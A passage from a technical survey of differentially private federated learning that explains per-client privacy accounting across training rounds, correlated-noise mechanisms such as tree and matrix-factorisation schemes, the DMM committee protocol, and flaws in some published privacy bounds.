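Published schemes that subtract or cancel noise do so to improve accuracy. Jiang and colleagues have the server remove surplus noise until exactly the planned amount remains, and GOPA and LightDP-FL cancel the clients' noise to make the average more accurate at a chosen level of privacy. NISS comes closest to claiming a privacy benefit from opposite signs, although the clients supply the noise. Yang, Zhou and colleagues report that NISS uploads resisted an image-reconstruction attack better than uploads with ordinary local noise. The attack used gradients from single uploads, where the shares from other clients double the noise variance, rather than the sum, where no noise remains at τ = 0.

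## Noise that partly cancels from one training round to the next

A client's privacy losses also accumulate over the rounds it joins, by sequential composition. In the hundred-client example with local noise of 4, a hundred rounds with independent noise raise the server's μ from 0.25 to 2.5 and an outsider's from 0.025 to 0.25. The losses grow more slowly if the client joins fewer rounds. Noise that partly cancels between rounds leaves the model more accurate than independent noise does at the same privacy loss.

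### Counting only the rounds a client joins

Most federated systems train with only some of their clients in each round, and a client loses no privacy in the rounds it sits out. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (Behnia, Birrell and colleagues, 2025) therefore accounts for each client's privacy loss separately. It proves that the privacy loss for a record depends only on the updates its own client has uploaded. The bound holds even if the server sends the client specially designed models, as long as the server knows the client's data only through those uploads. By the same counting, a client that joins ten of the hundred rounds in the example has a μ of 0.25 × √10 ≈ 0.79 with respect to the server, compared with 2.5 if it joined all hundred.

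Their method also gives every training batch a fixed size. Under the usual accounting, batch sizes vary at random, which in one of their examples made a client's memory use swing between 7 and 21 gigabytes, enough to make weaker machines drop out. Fixed batches need more noise, because a batch that includes an extra record has to leave another one out, so the sum of gradients can change by twice the clipping limit. Behnia and colleagues estimate that this lowers accuracy by about one percentage point.

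The loss falls further if the observer does not know which rounds a client joined. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation*, explain that an attacker must then consider many possible histories, which weakens the evidence from any one model. If each round's hundred clients are drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, the approximation used earlier for random batches gives the last figure below.

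| The client's participation over 100 rounds | μ to the server | μ to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Ten rounds, known to the observer | 0.79 | 0.079 |
| A random tenth of the rounds, unknown to the observer | does not apply | 0.025 |

Random selection does not help against the server, which usually knows who took part even under secure aggregation.

Xu, Hu and Kotevska (2025), in *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, overlook this point. (They are a different team from Clover's.) Their scheme, GDPFed, groups clients by how much privacy they want and picks a random fraction q of each group in every round. Clients add small shares of noise under secure aggregation, and the guarantee is meant to hold against a curious server. Over T rounds, the noise in a group's sum must have a standard deviation of at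 least σ times the clipping limit, where

σ² = 7q²T · (ε + 2 ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The factor q² is right for an observer who does not know which clients took part. But GDPFed's server picks the clients, so protecting a client from the server requires variance that grows with the number of rounds the client joins, about qT. With q = 0.01, 1,000 rounds, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives σ ≈ 4.1. A client joins about ten rounds, so its μ against the server is √10/4.1 ≈ 0.77. The server can then guess correctly 65 per cent of the time whether the client's data were included, whereas ε = 1 should limit its accuracy to about 55 per cent.

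Random choices that the client makes in private, such as which records go into a batch, do strengthen privacy against the server. Li and colleagues quote a rule for a client that trains on a random fraction q of its records. If the client's noise gives ε of at most 1 for the records used, the privacy loss for any record in the full dataset is about 2qε. A hospital that takes five steps with batches of 20 from 10,000 records has q = 0.01, so an ε of 1 becomes 0.02 for that round.

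### Subtracting half of the previous round's noise

Each round's update is added to the model, so after a hundred rounds the model contains the noise from all of them. If each round's noise is independent and has standard deviation 1, the total noise has standard deviation 10. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), a book-length introduction, describes ways to reduce this total by making each round's noise depend on earlier noise.

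The simplest version has a trusted server that subtracts part of the noise it added in the previous round. Let x_t be the sum of the clients' updates in round t, and let z_t be a fresh Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. The server publishes

y_1 = x_1 + z_1, and after that y_t = x_t + z_t − λz_{t−1},

where λ is between 0 and 1. Adding up n rounds gives the sum of all updates plus

z_n + (1 − λ)(z_1 + … + z_{n−1}).

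For λ = 0.5 and a hundred rounds, the variance of this noise is σ² · (1 + 99/4) = 25.75σ², so its standard deviation is about 5.1σ instead of 10σ.

Part of this gain goes back into privacy, because an observer can undo the subtraction. Adding λy_1 to y_2 removes z_1 and leaves x_2 + λx_1 + z_2. Continuing in the same way, the observer obtains for every round

r_t = x_t + λx_{t−1} + λ²x_{t−2} + … + z_t.

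The noises in this list are independent, and anyone can convert the list back into the published values, so the two contain the same information. A client that takes part once, with an update of norm 1, now affects its own round by 1, the next by λ, the one after by λ², and so on. The length of that whole effect is

√(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) ≤ 1/√(1 − λ²),

which is 1.155 for λ = 0.5. To keep μ unchanged, the server must make every z_t 1.155 times as large. The noise in the total is then 5.1 × 1.155 ≈ 5.9, compared with 10 for independent noise.

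| λ | Required increase in σ | Noise in the total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent noise) | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.155 | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

At λ = 1 the old noise cancels completely, so the running total contains only the latest draw of noise. But the observer then has a separately noised copy of the running total from each of the hundred rounds, and a client from the first round contributes to all of them. The increase in σ that this requires eliminates the entire gain.

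Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026) used this kind of noise in *DP-λCGD* to train on data held in one place, and found it more accurate than DP-SGD with independent noise. Their program regenerates the previous round's noise from a random seed, so it needs hardly any extra memory. Methods that reuse noise from further back usually have to store it, and each stored draw takes about 4 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) describes another compromise, limiting how many past rounds the noise can depend on.

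### Why the draws must stay secret

The guarantee holds only while the individual draws z_t are secret. If z_1 leaked, an observer could subtract it from the first release and recover x_1 exactly. Any seed that can regenerate the noise must also stay secret. In this central version the server knows every draw, so the noise protects clients only from outsiders.

The analysis must also treat the whole sequence as one release. For λ = 0.5, the noise in a single y_t has standard deviation 1.12σ, which on its own would give μ = 0.89/σ for a client that took part in that round. The correct value is 1.155/σ, because later releases help the observer estimate the earlier noise. NISS makes a similar error within a single round by analyzing each upload separately.

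If a client participates in rounds that are close together, repeated participation adds more to the privacy loss than it would with independent noise, because the client's effect on r_t has not yet faded when its next update arrives. In the worst case, the two point in the same direction. The figures below are the amounts of noise the total needs for μ = 1 after a hundred rounds.

| Rounds the client joins | Independent noise | λ = 0.5 |
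|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 5.9 |
| Ten, evenly spaced | 31.6 | 18.5 |
| Ten in a row | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| All hundred | 100 | 100.6 |

Correlated noise keeps its full benefit when a client's appearances are ten rounds apart, because the effect of the earlier appearance has almost vanished by then, but it loses most of that benefit when the client appears ten times in a row. A client that joins every round can move the total by 100. Post-processing cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, so the total needs noise of at least 100, and no arrangement of noise across rounds can improve on independent noise in that case. Operators who use correlated noise therefore often enforce a minimum gap between a client's appearances.

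### Trees and matrix factorisations

Noise can also depend on many earlier rounds. *Locally Differentially Private Online Federated Learning With Correlated Noise* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains the oldest method, the binary tree, with four inputs. The inputs are the leaves, two nodes above them hold the sums of the first and second pairs, and the top node holds the sum of all four. Each of the seven nodes gets its own noise. The running total after three inputs is the first pair's node plus the third leaf, so it contains two noise draws instead of three. The total after four inputs needs only the top node.

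With n inputs, each input appears in at most log₂(n) + 1 nodes of the tree, and this count determines how large each node's noise draw must be. A running total needs at most log₂(n) nodes. For 1,024 rounds, each draw must have √11 times the standard deviation needed for a single release, and a total contains at most ten draws. The noise in the total therefore has a standard deviation at most √110 ≈ 10.5 times that of a single release, compared with 32 times for independent noise.

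The tree and the λ scheme are both matrix factorisations. Let A be the square table of numbers with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Multiplying the list of updates x by A gives all the running totals. The designer splits A into a product BC and releases

B(Cx + z) = Ax + Bz.

The part in brackets is an ordinary Gaussian release with independent noise, and multiplying by B is post-processing. For a client that takes part once, the column of C with the largest norm determines how much noise is needed, while the rows of B determine how much of that noise reaches each total. If C leaves the updates unchanged, the noise added in each round is independent of the noise in other rounds. In training, each round's updates also depend on earlier releases, but Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Denisov and colleagues that the privacy guarantee still holds.

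One good choice is to make B and C equal, so that each is a square root of A. Each round's noise is then

z_t − (1/2)z_{t−1} − (1/8)z_{t−2} − (1/16)z_{t−3} − …,

and the scheme with λ = 0.5 consists of its first two terms. A computer can also search for the B and C with the smallest error, using only the number of rounds and the participation pattern, before training begins. For 1,024 rounds and clients that take part once, the methods compare as follows at equal μ.

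| Method | Largest noise in any running total |
|---|---|
| Independent noise | 32 |
| Binary tree | 10.5 |
| Previous round only, λ = 0.97 | 5.7 |
| Square root of A | 3.3 |

The last figure comes from adding up the squared weights directly. Zhang and colleagues quote a formula that grows at the right rate but gives 3.1, which is slightly too low, so an operator should set the noise from the actual weights.

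These methods are used in practice. According to *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, correlated noise protected the first production neural network trained directly on users' data whose developer announced a formal privacy guarantee.

### Correlated noise that each client adds itself

Clients that do not trust the server can correlate their own noise over time. Zhang and colleagues designed such a scheme for streaming data. Each client uses a new record for each training step and then discards it. The client adds correlated noise at each step, does not share the noise values, and uploads after every few steps. The privacy guarantee applies to one record at one client and holds against both the server and eavesdroppers.

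Each client adds enough noise for its own privacy guarantee without relying on other clients' noise, so taking several local steps does not cause the problem it caused in Heikkilä's analysis. Every upload is post-processing of the client's own noisy running totals. The proof assumes a limit on the size of each gradient. Neural network gradients have no such limit unless the client clips them, and the published algorithm has no clipping step.

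In one experiment, 20 clients each processed 4,000 records to train a simple classifier. Over 4,000 steps, independent noise in a running total grows to 63 times its size in one step, compared with about 3.7 times for the square-root method. At ε = 2 and ε = 0.5, with δ = 0.001, the classifiers with correlated noise were nearly as accurate as the one without noise. The classifier with independent noise had to learn in much smaller steps and was far less accurate.

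In a second experiment, ten clients trained a small neural network on handwritten digits at ε = 2. Final accuracy was about 90 per cent with correlated noise, similar to training without noise, and about 80 per cent with independent noise. Correlated noise still slowed learning at first. After 500 rounds with one step per round, accuracy was about 60 per cent with correlated noise and 70 per cent without noise. Uploading every four steps instead of every step reduced communication with little effect on accuracy.

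Correlated noise helps most when a client uses each record only once. Hospitals that repeatedly train on the same patients' records would lose part of the benefit.

### Passing old noise from one group of clients to the next

Local noise is still much larger than the small shares that suffice under secure aggregation. Combining small shares with correlation over time is difficult because part of the old noise has to be subtracted in later rounds, and the clients who drew it may have left. A trusted server could store the noise and do the subtraction, but it could then also remove the noise entirely.

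*DMM* (Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, 2024) solves this with secret sharing. The clients in a round form a committee. Each client splits its update and its noise into shares and distributes them among the committee, so that no small group can reconstruct either. The members add up the shares, combine them with shares of noise from earlier rounds, and send the result to the server. The server can reconstruct only the sum of the updates with the correlated noise added. The committee then splits its shares of the noise again and passes them to the next committee.

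In a naive scheme, every member would have to send a piece of every share to every member of the next committee. Bienstock and colleagues pack many numbers into each share, which keeps the communication per number constant as committees grow. Colluding clients and dropouts together must make up somewhat less than half of each committee. Within that limit, malicious clients can distort the model but cannot learn anyone else's update or cancel the noise of honest clients.

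The unit of protection is one client, and the observer includes the server. Apart from small corrections for rounding, the privacy loss is

μ = Δ · c / (σ√n),

where c is the clipping limit, n the committee size, σ each client's noise and Δ the largest effect that one client's participations can have through C. The formula credits the committee with the noise of all n members, but collusion and dropouts weaken the guarantee, as they do in other schemes with small shares. If a quarter of a committee colludes or drops out, the true μ is about 15 per cent higher, and it approaches 41 per cent higher as the fraction nears a half.

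Bienstock and colleagues tested DMM on next-word prediction with posts from Stack Overflow, over 2,052 rounds. Clients had to wait at least 342 rounds between appearances, so none could take part more than six times. Accuracy was five to six percentage points higher than with the independent noise of Kairouz and colleagues, and about the same as with correlated noise from a trusted server. The gain on handwritten characters was about four points. The comparison somewhat favours the older method, because its ε values are calculated on the assumption that the observer does not know who took part, while DMM's guarantee does not depend on that assumption.

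The cost depends heavily on the factorisation. The figures below are for committees of 64 clients on the next-word task.

| Method | Data sent per client per round | Computing time per client |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary secure aggregation, independent noise | 16.2 MB | 0.06 s |
| DMM with a tree | 25.1 MB | 0.41 s |
| DMM with the optimised factorisation | 4.68 GB | 7.69 s |

The optimised factorisation uses the noise of every earlier round, so each committee has to pass all of it on. The tree needs only about log₂(T) old sums after T rounds, so only the tree could realistically run on a phone.

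### A claimed limit on the loss over unlimited rounds

With all of these methods, the privacy loss keeps growing for a client that keeps taking part. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* that this loss can stay below a fixed limit however long training lasts, even with ordinary independent noise. The unit of protection is one record at one client. Each of m clients takes K local steps per round with learning rate η, clips its gradients to norm V, and adds noise of standard deviation σ to its model before uploading it.

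The result holds only for an observer who sees the final model but none of the uploads or earlier shared models. That excludes the server and the clients, so the limit could apply only to an outsider who obtains just the final model. Sun and colleagues say they aim to protect the models that the server sends back to clients, but their theorems cover only the last one.

The loss function must be smooth: its gradient may change by at most L times the distance between two models. It need not be convex. One round of training can then increase the distance between two models by a factor of at most ρ = (1 + ηL)^K. One round costs μ₁ = 2ηVK/(√m · σ), and for T rounds the theorem gives

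μ ≤ μ₁ · √[ (ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1) · (ρ^T − 1)/(ρ^T + 1) ].

The second fraction approaches 1 as T grows, so for ρ = 1.1 the total privacy loss would never exceed about 4.6 times the loss from one round. If the privacy loss against an outsider is μ = 0.025 for one round, the limit is 0.115. Under ordinary composition, the loss reaches 0.25 after a hundred rounds and keeps rising.

The theorem cannot hold for all smooth loss functions, because smoothness limits how curved the loss can be but doesn't require any curvature. Suppose the loss is a straight slope in one direction, and the protected record determines whether it slopes up or down. The record then shifts the model the same way by the same amount every round. After T rounds, the total shift is T times the first one, while the noise has grown only by a factor of √T. The final model alone therefore reveals the full √T · μ₁, or 0.25 after a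 hundred rounds, which is more than twice the theorem's limit.

The gap is in how the proof compares two training runs, one with the record and one with a replacement. The proof constructs an imaginary run that moves from one to the other, closing a chosen fraction of the distance in each round. Each fraction must be between 0 and 1, but the published formula is the smallest possible total only if the first fraction may be larger than 1. For ρ = 1.1, it would have to be about 1.9. Within those limits, the best the method can give is √T · μ₁, the same as ordinary composition.

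Earlier work that Sun and colleagues build on showed that the privacy loss has a fixed limit when the training loss is strongly convex, a condition neural networks do not meet. With small enough steps, each round then shrinks the distance between two runs by a factor c below 1. A record's old contributions fade, so its total effect levels off at 1/(1 − c) times one round's effect, while the noise levels off at 1/√(1 − c²) times one round's noise. The privacy loss is therefore at most √((1 + c)/(1 − c)) times μ₁, or about 4.4 times μ₁ for c = 0.9.

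Sun and colleagues also analyse learning rates that shrink over time, and here their conclusion holds for a simpler reason. If the rate in round t is η/t and the noise stays the same, the record's possible influence also shrinks as 1/t. Ordinary composition gives a total of

μ₁ · √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.28μ₁,

which is lower than their limit of 1.41μ₁. It needs no smoothness, and it holds even for someone who sees every round's model. The drawback is that late rounds add as much noise as early ones but teach the model very little.

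They obtain another limit for FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises moving away from the shared model as NbAFL does, with α in place of λ. This theorem requires α > L, and the straight slope contradicts it too. But the penalty does limit the privacy loss in a single round. It keeps each local model within V/α of the shared model, so one record can change an upload by at most 2V/α, however many local steps the client takes. In a test on CIFAR-10, a penalty of α = 0.1 reduced the distance between two runs that differed in their data from 31.3 to 18.5, and accuracy stayed at about 61 per cent. With α = 1, the distance fell to 6.3, but accuracy dropped to 56 per cent.

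Sun and colleagues also ran attacks, and the success of most of them levelled off with noise. In one, an attacker intercepted uploads without knowing who had sent them and tried to identify ten target clients among a hundred. Without noise, the attacker identified all ten from round 600 onwards. With noise of 0.1, the attacker identified two after 200 rounds and never more than four in 1,000 rounds. The main experiments used shrinking learning rates, for which ordinary composition already predicts that the privacy loss levels off.
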